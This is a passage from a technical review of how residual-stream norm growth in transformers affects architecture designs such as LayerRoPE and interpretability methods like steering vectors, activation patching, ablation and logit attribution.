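But Luo and colleagues tested a different rule, which averages the cumulative stream at different depths, while the Kimi Team averages individual outputs or the sums of separate blocks. The embedding is part of every cumulative vector in the average, and the most recent output is part of only one, so equal weights strongly favour early content. The vectors are also so similar that there is little basis for weighting one above another, and Luo and colleagues found that the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in deep layers.

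The training runs were also short. The model with 1.04 billion parameters was trained on about 0.33 billion tokens, and the model with 7.57 billion parameters on about 1.3 billion. These results are weak evidence of how the Kimi Team's rule performs in a long run.

Delta Block is more relevant to growth because it keeps the ordinary running sum and adds a weighted average of earlier changes to each sublayer's input. In *Depth Memory*, González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026) also keep the ordinary stream and add a separate memory of earlier outputs that every sublayer can read. They report lower perplexity than tuned Pre-LN and Attention Residuals at 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. If Attention Residuals helped mainly by removing growth, designs that keep the growing sum should not do as well. The results from both groups therefore suggest that access to individual earlier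 outputs may matter more than the norm, although each group was testing its own method against rivals and independent comparisons would be more convincing.

### Enlarging the stream: LayerRoPE

LayerRoPE lets the stream grow more than in Pre-LN. It scales both the input and the output of each block:

x ← x + cₗ ⊙ f(bₗ ⊙ x/rms(x))

An ordinary model learns a separate gain vector for every normalization. In LayerRoPE, all layers share one vector for attention inputs, one for attention outputs, and likewise for the MLP. For layer l, the model multiplies the shared vector by

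A · l^β

where A and β are learned numbers. It also rotates pairs of coordinates in the gain vector by angles that depend on depth, which changes the emphasis on individual coordinates but not the vector's length.

In the language-model experiments, β started at −0.5, so LayerRoPE began training with the same input damping as LayerNorm Scaling, and it damped the outputs too. Training then reversed the output damping, so in the finished models deeper blocks receive smaller inputs but multiply their outputs by larger factors.

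Srivastava and Kanan trained models with 58 million to 1.3 billion parameters on up to 107 billion tokens. LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every size. They estimate that it needed 3.4 times less compute to match the loss of the largest Pre-LN model. At the largest size, its average accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 48.0% for Pre-LN.

They measured the variance in a separate set of shorter runs:

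| Design, at 1.3 billion parameters | Loss without LayerRoPE | Loss with LayerRoPE | Increase in final variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.648 | 2.505 | 4-fold |
| Peri-LN | 2.584 | 2.511 | 94-fold |

The loss was lower despite the higher variance, but it improved less where the variance increased more, so the variance does not explain the improvement. A 4-fold increase in variance only doubles the norm. If the average includes tokens with massive activations, a few such tokens could account for much of the 94-fold increase.

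The short runs may also exaggerate the advantage over Pre-LN. Pre-LN's best learning rate in those runs was 0.0005, the highest at which it trained stably. Srivastava and Kanan used 0.002 in the longer runs, where the learning rate rose over the first 10% of training instead of the first 1%. Pre-LN may have been limited by the short warm-up rather than by its norm.

#### Why a larger stream can go with more influence

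The next table shows what happens if the write at layer l has norm l^β, for different values of β. The stream starts with norm 1, and each of the 24 layers adds one orthogonal write.

| β | Squared norm at the end | Last write, relative to the stream it joins | First write, relative to the final stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.8 | 9% | 46% |
| 0 | 25 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 301 | 29% | 6% |
| 1 | 4,901 | 36% | 1% |

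In these examples, late layers have the most influence in the networks with the most growth, because larger writes from those layers increase both. The curse-of-depth argument leads to the opposite conclusion under the assumption that the size of the layers' response stays fixed while the variance rises. Steeper growth also makes early writes fade faster, unless later layers renew them.

LayerRoPE's results therefore count against the claim that a large norm is harmful in itself. They are compatible with the narrower claim that deep layers are wasted when their updates are too small relative to the residual stream.

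Srivastava and Kanan added LayerRoPE to Parcae, a looped language model with 770 million parameters. The norm of its recurrent vector rose to about a billion, compared with about a thousand in the original model, and perplexity fell from 12.49 to 12.09.

#### Networks with up to 512 layers

To test depth separately, Srivastava and Kanan trained models with 48 to 512 layers on 2.6 billion tokens. LayerRoPE's loss fell almost steadily up to 512 layers and was the lowest at every depth. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even with its learning rate tuned at each depth.

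DeepNet also improved at every depth, though its loss stayed well above LayerRoPE's. It is a form of Post-LN that multiplies the stream by a constant before each addition and then normalizes the sum:

x ← Norm(αx + f(x))

Of the two designs that kept improving with extra layers, one enlarged the norm of the residual stream and the other reset it after every sublayer, which kept it from growing with depth. So the norm did not determine whether extra layers helped.

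These networks were only 128 coordinates wide, compared with 2,048 in the 1.3-billion-parameter models, and the main comparison used one random seed at 512 layers. The results show that networks with LayerRoPE can train at extreme depth, but they don't show that a model of normal proportions would benefit from hundreds of layers.

### Growth or the changes that come with it

At 6.7 billion parameters, damping and enlarging the stream both gave a lower loss than Pre-LN. The loss was 2.545 with Pre-LN, 2.464 with LayerNorm Scaling, which damps the stream, and 2.377 with LayerRoPE, which enlarges it. These results would be hard to explain by the size of the stream alone.

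LayerNorm Scaling and LayerRoPE both give deeper blocks smaller inputs, which in effect lowers the learning rate of those blocks. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, changes each weight by an amount that depends mainly on the learning rate and only weakly on the size of the gradient. The resulting change in a matrix's output is proportional to the length of its input. At the start of training, LayerNorm Scaling makes the input at layer 24 about a fifth as long as usual, so a training step changes the output of the first matrix about a fifth as much.

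This could make training more stable and allow a higher overall learning rate. At 1.3 billion parameters, Srivastava and Kanan used learning rates of 0.002 for Pre-LN, 0.008 for LayerNorm Scaling and 0.032 for LayerRoPE. But there must be other ways to gain stability, because Peri-LN was also trained at 0.008 and its blocks receive inputs of normal size.

LayerRoPE's rotation is another confound, because it lowers the loss without lengthening the gain vectors. In Peri-LN models with 134 million parameters, the full method lowered the loss by 0.047, depth-dependent scaling alone by 0.037, and rotation alone by 0.019. At least part of the benefit therefore doesn't come directly from enlarging the stream.

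A more direct test would keep the smaller inputs of LayerNorm Scaling but multiply each block's output by √l. The attention scores would still be smaller, but the two factors would cancel for the copied values, so attention would add vectors about as long as those in Pre-LN to the stream. If the loss were still lower than Pre-LN's, smaller variance could not explain the improvement. LayerRoPE comes close to this test, since its deeper blocks take smaller inputs and add larger outputs. Its low loss makes it more likely that LayerNorm Scaling, where it helps, does so because of the smaller inputs rather than the smaller stream.

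## Choosing the size of a steering vector

Researchers can change a language model's behaviour without retraining it by adding a steering vector to the residual stream. They usually build this vector from examples. A common method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), takes pairs of texts that show opposite behaviours, such as flattering the user and disagreeing with the user, and averages the differences between their residual streams. The researcher then chooses a layer at which to add the vector and a coefficient to multiply it by.

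The same added vector is a different intervention at each layer because the stream gets longer with depth. Suppose the stream has norm 100 at layer 5 and grows at GPT-2 XL's rate of 4.5% per layer. A researcher adds a vector of norm 100, orthogonal to the stream, at one of four layers:

| Layer | Norm of the stream | Vector's norm relative to the stream | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1.00 | 45° |
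| 17 | 170 | 0.59 | 31° |
| 29 | 288 | 0.35 | 19° |
| 41 | 488 | 0.20 | 12° |

Comparing layers using a vector of one fixed size therefore also compares strong interventions with weak ones. Steering may seem to work poorly at an early layer because the vector is too large relative to the residual stream, and at a late layer because it is too small.

### The relative coefficient

The remedy is to give the size of the vector relative to the stream:

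η = ‖added vector‖/‖x‖

The ratio η of the steering vector's norm to the stream's norm is the relative contribution from earlier sections, applied to a vector that a researcher adds rather than one that a layer writes. A steering vector orthogonal to the stream rotates it by arctan η, which is 45 degrees for η = 1, 27 degrees for 0.5 and 17 degrees for 0.3. In a Pre-LN model, the next sublayer's input depends only on the stream's direction, so for a given steering vector this angle determines the input at that position.

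If the vector is not orthogonal to the stream, the turn θ also depends on the angle φ between them:

tan θ = η sin φ/(1 + η cos φ)

If a steering vector is as long as the stream and at 60 degrees to it, adding it turns the stream by 30 degrees, but subtracting it turns the stream by 60 degrees. Coefficients of +1 and −1 are then unequal interventions, even though η is the same for both.

There is some evidence that η predicts side effects. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal. Raj chose strengths intended to lower the score on any of three benchmarks by at most 3 percentage points, then measured the loss on Wikipedia text, which had not been used to choose the strengths. Perplexity rose by 6.6% on average. Across 56 settings, the rank correlation between η and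 the increase in loss was 0.82, and within single models it ranged from 0.56 to 0.91.

A steering vector's size does not explain its intended effect, though. When Raj added random vectors with the same norms as the steering vectors, the probability of the targeted answer moved by about 0.001, compared with an average of 0.124 for the steering vectors.

### Dilution over later layers

Like anything a layer adds to the residual stream, a steering vector shrinks relative to the stream in later layers. At 4.5% growth per layer, the stream's norm grows by a factor of 1.045³⁰, or about 3.7, over 30 layers. A vector that starts at 30% of the stream's norm, and that no later layer strengthens or removes, ends at 0.30/3.7, or about 8%. To end at 30%, it would have to start at 1.12 times the stream's norm, which would turn the stream by 48 degrees.

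The 8% describes only the vector itself. The layers in between read a stream whose direction has changed, so they write different outputs, which can amplify or cancel the vector's effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) suggests that these changes matter a great deal. The researchers trained a separate steering vector for each of several layers. They then added a vector at an early layer and compared the resulting shift in the stream at each later layer with the vector trained for that layer. The similarity fell quickly with distance, until the two were nearly orthogonal.

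Dilution also means that no single measure of size makes steering vectors comparable across layers in every respect. Vectors with the same size relative to the stream change its direction equally at the layers where they are added. To make up equal shares of the final stream, they need the same absolute size, assuming later layers don't alter them.

This difference seems to explain a result in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which tests steering with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into more interpretable directions. In a model with 2 billion parameters, steering worked at layer 22 but made the text incoherent at layer 24. The norm of the stream was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, and the paper attributes the incoherence to the same coefficients producing 2.5 times as much force. But each coefficient was multiplied by the stream's norm, so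 the force relative to the stream was the same at both layers. The direct effect on the prediction did differ, because by layer 24 a vector added at layer 22 would have shrunk 2.5-fold relative to the stream, while a vector added at layer 24 was still at full size.

### Very large vectors

When the added vector is far longer than the stream, it dilutes later writes so much that they no longer matter. In an experiment on GPT-2, researchers added a vector with a huge coefficient to the stream at layer 20. They read the model's prediction at each layer with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a small trained correction for every layer. At the first few positions, where the vector was added, the prediction hardly changed after layer 20.

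Because they read a normalized stream, later sublayers still write vectors of ordinary length. Say the stream has norm 100, the steering vector has norm 10,000, and each of the 28 remaining layers writes a vector of norm 100. If these writes are orthogonal to the stream and to each other, together they have norm 529 and turn the stream by only 3 degrees. Even if they all point the same way, they can turn it by at most 16 degrees. With b as the coefficient and v as the steering vector, the final normalization gives

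Norm(b · v + small terms) ≈ Norm(v)

so the original content of the stream has almost no influence on the prediction at that position, and raising b further changes nothing.

Such a vector does not necessarily ruin the rest of the text. Attention at other positions also takes the normalized stream as input, so it receives a vector of ordinary length from the overwritten position. Continuations can stay sensible as long as later positions did not depend on the information that the vector obscured. OLMo 2 does not normalize the input to attention, so one enormous vector could dominate the attention average at every position that attends to it.

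The result is worse if the researcher adds the vector at all positions, including those from which the model predicts the next token. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves a limiting result for this case as the coefficient grows. The residual stream carries the full steering vector to the output, while the response of the later layers stays bounded. If the vector is the same at every position, the final normalization then gives nearly the same result everywhere, and the model predicts the same next token regardless of the text. A huge coefficient is therefore tolerable at a few early positions of a prompt but not throughout the generated text.

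### How papers set the size

#### Raw vectors and fixed coefficients

The simplest practice is to multiply the steering vector by a fixed number without first normalizing its length. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately does this with vectors computed by subtracting the average residual stream for 152 neutral words from the residual stream for a concept.

Scaling a raw difference vector by a fixed multiple is less arbitrary than giving it a fixed norm, because the differences between examples tend to grow with the stream. At layers 22 to 24 of the vision-language model in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), the stream's mean norm is between 244 and 391, and the raw steering vectors have norms between 33 and 59. If the smallest vector norm goes with the smallest stream norm and the largest with the largest, the vector's norm is about 14% of the stream's at the low end and 15% at the high end.

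*FearCaut-Qwen* uses these numbers to argue against using the stream's norm as the unit. A coefficient of 1 would then give a vector about seven times as long as any contrast in the data, which would push the stream far outside its usual range. That is a good reason not to start at 1, but no reason to avoid the unit, since a coefficient of 0.14 on the stream's scale is the same intervention as a coefficient of 1 on the raw vector's scale.

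#### Scaling by the norm of the stream

Researchers at Anthropic report all their steering strengths relative to the average norm of the stream at the same layer. In Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors for emotions at a strength of 0.5 and asked it to choose between activities. A "blissful" vector raised an activity's preference score by 212 points on average, and a "hostile" one lowered it by 303. (The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess.)

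Each vector was added at several middle layers, and these additions accumulate. If three consecutive layers each received a vector at the full coefficient of 0.5, with the vectors pointing the same way and the stream otherwise unchanged, the coefficients would add up to 1.5 and the stream would turn by 56 degrees instead of 27. A relative coefficient is therefore informative only alongside the number of layers that receive it.

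In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) scale the steering vector by each token's norm instead of a layer average, so all tokens turn by similar angles. They tried strengths up to the token's full norm and kept the best one for each concept. With a layer average, a vector intended to be 0.3 times a token's norm is 0.6 times the norm of a token at half the average. If the vector is orthogonal to the residual stream, it turns that token's stream by 31 degrees instead of 17.

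#### Rotations that keep the norm

A third approach rotates the residual stream without changing its norm. *Angular Steering* (2025) does this within a fixed two-dimensional plane, so the researcher chooses an angle instead of a coefficient. The paper's motivation is that the norm grew exponentially with depth in all the models tested, at different rates even within one model family, which makes raw magnitudes unreliable.

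Rotating the stream by 45 degrees towards an orthogonal vector gives the next sublayer of a Pre-LN model the same input as adding that vector at a relative size of 1, because normalization removes the difference in length. The two interventions differ in their effect on later writes. The addition leaves the stream 41% longer, so an orthogonal write that would have been 30% of the stream is now 21% of it, and turns it by 12 degrees instead of 17. After a rotation, later writes keep their usual influence, so they can correct the intervention more easily, but they can also do more harm if it has disturbed them.

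This might help explain a result in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), which separates the change in angle from the change in norm. When the change in angle was large, methods that strictly preserved the norm sometimes raised perplexity sharply and greatly reduced the model's capability. A variant of CAA that did not preserve the norm often did better on both measures. Two norm-preserving methods also behaved differently from each other, so the norm alone does not determine how stable steering is.

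Xenos and colleagues tested their own steering method against baselines that included Angular Steering and CAA. They scored three models out of 100 for expressing an emotion while staying fluent and relevant. The models scored between 16.5 and 23.2 without steering, between 18.1 and 27.2 with Angular Steering, and between 58.6 and 78.9 with CAA. The two baselines differ in more than the norm, but keeping the norm gave no advantage in this comparison. *Selective Steering* (2026) also argues that Angular Steering's transformation does not keep the norm.

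### Comparing layers at the same relative size

Raj added vectors of the same relative size (η = 0.20) at seven depths, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through each of four models, and measured how steering one behaviour changed each of the other six. This gave 1,176 measurements. The average change was about 0.036 at 42% of the depth, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths.

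This test measures spillover between behaviours, so it does not directly show where a vector best controls its own behaviour. Raj searched for those layers separately, using unmatched coefficients. The best layers were at 35% to 52% of the depth in the two Llama models and Mistral, and at 63% to 70% in Qwen2.5. The matched peak therefore agrees with the best layers in every model except Qwen2.5.

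Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found a later peak. They built vectors for concepts such as Paris and measured how much each vector raised the probability of related words compared with words for a control concept, such as Tokyo. At a relative size of 1, the effect grew with depth between 40% and 90% of the way through the model. When they also varied the strength and tested on concepts not used to choose the settings, steering worked best at 80% depth in all five Qwen3 models in the main analysis. This was the deepest option in that search, so the true optimum may be later.

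The peaks may differ because the two studies used different measures. A vector for Paris can raise the probability of "Paris" directly through the final residual stream, and a vector added at a late layer has lost little of its relative size by then. Changing which of two answers a model prefers may require more processing by later layers, which would favour adding the vector in the middle of the network. Neither study tested this explanation.

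*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) instead matches absolute size, which puts late layers at a disadvantage if the stream is growing. The experiment took 72 cases in which a disturbance had damaged the model's answer, and pushed the stream part of the way back towards its undisturbed state. In each case, every layer received a push of the same norm. The improvement in the margin of the correct answer was:

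| Layer | 40 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.155 | 0.269 | 0.465 | 0.417 |

Late layers still performed best, even though their steering vectors were smaller relative to the residual stream. Matching relative size across layers would have made those vectors longer, which would probably have widened the gap between layers 40 and 54, but could have changed the order of layers 54 and 56.

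Steering can also fail in late layers for reasons unrelated to vector size. *Line of Sight* (2025) found that vectors of the same magnitude, added at image tokens in a vision-language model, had less effect in deeper layers. Growth in the residual stream norm could produce this pattern, but the paper also set the whole stream at those tokens to zero, which removes everything there regardless of the norm. After layer 12, this barely changed the coherence of the output. The model had apparently stopped using the image tokens by then, so a larger vector would not have helped much. Steering should therefore still work better in early layers when vectors are scaled to match the stream's norm.

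*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a less secure case for steering in late layers. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with fixed coefficients generally gave better MMLU accuracy in later layers, and large coefficients did damage in early ones. The paper attributes the different effects of the same coefficient across layers to growth of the norm. Using smaller vectors in early layers might therefore reduce those layers' disadvantage.

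None of these studies ranks the same layers at both fixed and matched size using the same vectors and measure. For image tokens, the best layer seems to stay the same when sizes are matched, and this is probably also true for the corrective pushes. For ordinary steering, the evidence is too indirect to say.

Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering first rises with strength and then falls as the output degrades, so at η = 1 one layer may be past its peak while another is still short of it. Comparing layers at a single matched size is therefore not quite the right test. It is safer to try a wide range of strengths at every layer and compare the best results at an equal loss of capability. The units then hardly matter, because each layer gets the strength that suits it. Raj's layer search comes close to this, with eight nonzero coefficients at each of nine candidate layers, but it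 did not account for capability and could miss a layer that needed a strength outside its range.

### Models, tokens and misleading averages

Norms differ so much between models that a coefficient tells the reader almost nothing without them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives the mean norm at the steered layer of three models, along with the main coefficients used for vectors of norm 1:

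| Model | Mean norm of the stream | Main coefficient | Coefficient relative to the mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,577 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| Gemma | 772 | 400 | 0.52 |
| Llama | 35 | 10 | 0.29 |

A coefficient of 10 is 29% of the residual stream norm in the Llama model and 0.6% in the Qwen model. The coefficients used here are larger for Qwen, which has the larger norm, but relative to the norm they are still about twice as large in Qwen as in Llama.

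A second problem with the Qwen figure is that its mean covers all the prompt tokens, including the opening tokens of the chat template, and a few tokens with massive activations can inflate such an average. The generated tokens had a mean norm of only about 840, so a coefficient of 1,000 has a relative size of 1.19 on those tokens. That turns a stream orthogonal to the vector by 50 degrees, instead of the 32 that the table implies. The measured norms support the larger relative size, because steering multiplied the norm by 1.57, while a relative size of 0.63 would have multiplied it by 1.18.

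Measuring the norm on the tokens that will receive the vector avoids this error. Using the median also helps, and *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) scales its vectors by the layer's median norm. The choice matters more for some models than for others. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* reports that norms at the last prompt token are fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but vary much more in Gemma, so a single average fits Gemma's tokens poorly.

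Raw units can also distort comparisons between models of different sizes. In Wu and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 models, the norm of a raw difference vector was between 12% and 27% of the stream's norm, with no steady relation to model size. Larger models appeared easier to steer when they used raw vectors, a fixed layer and a simple measure of success. The trend disappeared when they scaled the vectors by the stream's norm and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts. It also disappeared when they kept the raw vectors and fixed layer but used a stricter measure of success, so the units were only part of the problem.

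Scaling a steering vector by each token's own norm may disrupt the attention sink at the first token, which later tokens depend on. If the first token's norm is 100 times the usual one, a relative coefficient of 0.3 adds a vector 30 times as long as an ordinary token's residual vector, and changes the first token's direction as much as any other token's. With a layer average that excludes the first token, the same coefficient adds only 0.3% of the first token's norm. Researchers who scale token by token can avoid the problem by not steering the first token.

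## Patching, ablation and attribution when scale varies by layer

Researchers also intervene on the residual stream to find out which parts of a model cause a behaviour. They swap vectors between runs, delete the output of single components, or add noise. Many of these tests compare layers, so the results can depend on the stream's norm at each layer.

### Replacing a vector at the same layer

Activation patching uses two runs of a model, usually one on a prompt it answers correctly and one on a slightly changed prompt it gets wrong. Researchers copy an activation from the first run into the second and check whether the model now answers correctly. If they replace a whole residual stream vector with the one from the same layer and token position, the two vectors usually have similar norms, so the swap mainly changes the direction. Swapping vectors between the first token and an ordinary one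 can also change the norm by a factor of ten or more.

Replacing a vector with an average of many vectors is riskier. Csordás and colleagues replaced a token's stream with the mean over many tokens and examples at that layer, to find out how deep in the network the model still needs the token. Unrelated vectors partly cancel when averaged, so the mean is shorter than a typical vector. If it is half as long, a later write that would have turned the stream by 17 degrees turns it by 31. If the mean includes first tokens, their massive activations can dominate it.

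### Moving a vector between layers

Suppose the stream's norm grows by 4.5% per layer, from 100 at layer 5 to 488 at layer 41. Ordinary writes are 30% as long as the stream, so they have norms of 30 and 146 at these layers. A researcher moves a vector from one of these layers to the other and either replaces the stream with it or adds it to the stream. All the vectors are orthogonal.

| Move | Norm of the moved vector | Norm of the stream it meets | After replacement, turn caused by the next ordinary write | After addition, turn of the stream |
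|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 to layer 41 | 100 | 488 | 56° | 12° |
| Layer 41 to layer 5 | 488 | 100 | 3.5° | 78° |
| Either, rescaled to the stream's norm | same as the stream | 100 or 488 | 17° | 45° |

When a researcher replaces the stream with a vector from another layer, the next sublayer reads the same input whether or not they rescale the vector, because normalization removes its length. Rescaling matters in later layers. A vector from an early layer is too short at layer 41, so later writes soon outweigh it. After seven more layers it makes up 22% of the stream's length, compared with 74% if rescaled. A vector from a late layer is too long at layer 5, so the next layers can hardly change it. If the researcher adds the vector to the stream instead, the wrong scale matters immediately, because it sets how far the stream's direction turns.

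Activation oracles depend on moves like these. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in plain language. They take stream vectors from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through a model and add them to the oracle's own stream after its second layer, at placeholder tokens. Each vector v first gets the norm of the stream h that it joins:

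h ← h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

An orthogonal vector therefore turns the stream by 45 degrees, whichever layer it came from.

Activation oracles add the injected vector to the residual stream because replacing the stream made its norm grow excessively during training. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports growth of about five orders of magnitude. One possible reason is that later writes change a longer vector proportionally less. If the injected vector is rescaled to the norm of the vector it replaces, training can reduce the effect of later writes on it by lengthening the original. The next sublayer's input stays the same because it is normalized.

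Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that doubling the strength of the added vector raised the score on a hallucination test from 79% to 85%. Doubling turns the stream by 63 degrees instead of 45. They also tried replacing the token's embedding with a vector scaled by a fixed number, and every such run on Qwen3-8B did much worse. The two methods differ in the layer, the scaling rule and whether the vector is added or replaces the original, and they did not test these differences separately.

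### Noise of a fixed size

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate of GPT-2 XL's stream adds a vector of norm about 40. This rotates a stream of norm 100 by about 22 degrees and a stream of norm 488 by about 5. A test that uses the same noise at every layer will make late layers look more robust than early ones, even if both are equally sensitive to a change in direction. Scaling the noise to the stream's rms at each layer makes the initial rotation equal, but the tests still differ because noise added at an early layer passes through more of the network.

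### Removing a write

Ablation removes a component's output to see what the model loses. It also changes the norm of the stream, which changes the normalized size of everything that remains. Suppose a stream of norm 10 includes a write of norm 3 that is orthogonal to the rest. Without the write, the norm is √91, or about 9.54. The next normalization divides by this smaller number, so every other part of the stream becomes about 4.8% larger in the normalized vector.

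Removing a write shortens the stream if the cosine between the write and the full stream is more than half the ratio of the write's length to the stream's. Removing a write that partly cancels the stream can instead make the stream longer. The effect shrinks as the stream grows with depth. If the same kind of write is only 6% of the stream's length by the end of the network, removing it there enlarges everything else by about 0.2% after normalization.

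Fading also affects tests of which layers build on each other. Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's write from the input of each later layer in turn, without passing the change on, and measured how much the later layer's write changed. As the stream grows, subtracting the same write changes the direction of a distant layer's input less than that of a nearby layer's. Neighbouring layers should therefore seem more strongly connected because of scale alone. But the strongest links in Llama 3.1 70B were not always between nearby layers, so fading can't explain the whole pattern.

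### Self-repair through normalization

Removing an attention head often damages a prediction less than the head's own contribution would suggest, because the rest of the network compensates. This effect is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024) showed in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that part of it comes from the final normalization.

Let S be the scale that the final normalization divides by in the normal run, and S′ the scale after the ablation. The logit of a token is its score before the model turns scores into probabilities. If no later component responds, the logit changes by

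(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution to the logit, measured at the original scale. The first term is the repair. Take a token with a logit of 10 and a head that contributes 0.5 of it. With a fixed scale, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.31, and if S/S′ is 1.05, by 0.025. At 1.06, it rises by 0.07, so deleting a helpful head appears to help the model.

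Rushing and Nanda measured this on ordinary text, looking at the 2% of tokens to which each head contributed most. For one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 for every token when they set the head's output to zero, for 99% of tokens when they replaced it with the head's average output, and for 91% when they replaced it with the head's output on unrelated text. They argue that a head with a large direct effect tends to point in the same direction as the residual stream because other components are predicting the same token. Setting such a head's output to zero can reduce the norm of the final residual stream by around 5%.

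The paper estimates that normalization repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect, but warns that this is only a rough indication. Repair varied so much between tokens that the paper limits each token's value to between 0% and 100%, and raising negative values to zero pushes the average up. In places, the paper also describes the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and the network restores 0.6, of which normalization supplies 0.3, then normalization repairs 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair.

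#### Later measurements

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) confirms the effect but finds it smaller. The paper tests GPT-2 XL on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", after removing the heads that retrieve the right name. With ten heads removed, the network restored 0.97 logits of the right name's lead over the wrong one. Other heads and MLP blocks supplied 0.51, and heads that normally suppress the right name supplied 0.32 by suppressing it less. That leaves about 0.14, or 14% of the repair, for the final normalization. Its contribution never exceeded 0.21 logits and turned slightly negative after about 140 heads were removed.

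This counts only the final normalization. A shorter stream also gives later blocks a stronger version of everything else, and the method attributes their response to the blocks themselves. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads for the same kind of sentence in GPT-2 small and measured how much more important every other head became. When they held the normalization scales at their values from the normal run, the eight known backup heads kept about 80% of their increase. The average increase among the other heads fell below zero, which made the backup heads easier to identify. Rescaling therefore added a background signal across many heads but did not create the backup behaviour.

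The smallest estimate comes from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. In four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, renormalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. But they moved one or two neurons towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, which should change the stream's length much less than deleting a whole head. Many of the compensating neurons also changed from opposing the model's answer to supporting it. Renormalization cannot reverse an effect's sign, because it only multiplies the effect by a number slightly above 1.

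The size of an ablation's effect depends on how the researcher removes the component. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization scale fixed.

### Direct logit attribution

The final stream is the sum of the embedding and all the writes, so researchers can ask how much each write adds to a token's logit. Direct logit attribution computes this by fixing the scale S of the final normalization at its value in the run. Leaving out constant offsets and folding the gains into the output vector u of the token,

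logit = (w₁ · u)/S + (w₂ · u)/S + …

where the w's are the embedding and the writes. The shares add up to the logit only if every term has the same divisor. Suppose S is 10, three writes have dot products of 30, 20 and −10 with u, and the rest of the stream contributes nothing. The logit is 4, and the shares are 3, 2 and −1. If a researcher instead normalized each write by its own rms, say 2, 5 and 1, the shares would be 15, 4 and −10. These add up to 9, a score that the model never produced.

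The writes of norm 30 at layer 5 and 146 at layer 41 turn their local streams equally, but in the final stream both are divided by the same S, so the later write is almost five times as long. Effects on the next layer should therefore be compared relative to the local stream, and direct effects on the prediction relative to the final scale. Raw norms from different prompts or token positions are not comparable even for direct effects, because S differs between them.

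The logit lens divides by a different scale at each layer, so growth in the stream norm alone can change its readings. In GPT-2 XL, a write whose dot product with u is 20 would contribute 8 logits at a stream norm of 100 (an rms of 2.5), but 1.6 at a norm of 488 (an rms of 12.2).

Gupta and colleagues used the logit lens on six Pythia models and found that, in the four smaller ones, the correct name's lead rose above its final value across layers and then fell. They suggest that the smaller models rely more on late heads to correct this overshoot, but part of the fall could be dilution by unrelated writes to the residual stream. Their better evidence comes from measuring contributions at the fixed final scale. By that measure, the suppressing heads removed about 25% of the final lead in the 410-million-parameter model and about 5% in the 12-billion-parameter one.

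#### What a fixed scale leaves out

Fixed-scale attribution divides up the logit the model produced. It does not predict the effect of removing a write from the final stream, because removal would also change S. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the attribution with the true effect of removal for every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect.

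The rescaling term explains how the gap can be so large. If a head contributes 0.05 to a logit of 10 and removing it shortens the stream by 0.5%, the two effects almost cancel. Most heads contribute little to any one token's logit, so a tiny change in scale can matter as much as the contribution. If the logits were not centred on zero, part of the error could also be a shift common to all tokens, which does not affect the probabilities.

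Holding the scale fixed also hides the effect of components that work by changing it. Some neurons in the last MLP block, known as confidence neurons, write large vectors that affect all logits about equally. By increasing the stream's norm, they shrink the differences between logits and make the model less confident. Direct logit attribution would assign them almost no role in choosing between tokens, although removing them raises the loss.

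### Gradient approximations to patching

Activation patching needs a new run for every activation it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of the output. This assumes the output responds linearly to each change, but normalization violates that assumption when the patch replaces a whole residual stream vector.

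Suppose a patch replaces x with an orthogonal vector y of the same length. This changes the normalized vector from N(x) to N(y). But the derivative of normalization at x is zero along x, so the linear estimate omits the part of the change that removes the old content. The estimate is N(x) + N(y), which includes the new content but keeps all of the old.

Treating the scale as a constant fixes this case. The estimated change is then (y − x)/rms(x), and adding it to N(x) gives exactly N(y) when x and y have equal norms. The estimate is wrong when x and y differ only in length. If y = 2x, the normalized vector does not change, but the fixed-scale estimate doubles it. Holding the scale constant therefore suits patches between vectors of similar length from the same layer, but not patches between distant layers or between ordinary tokens and attention sinks.

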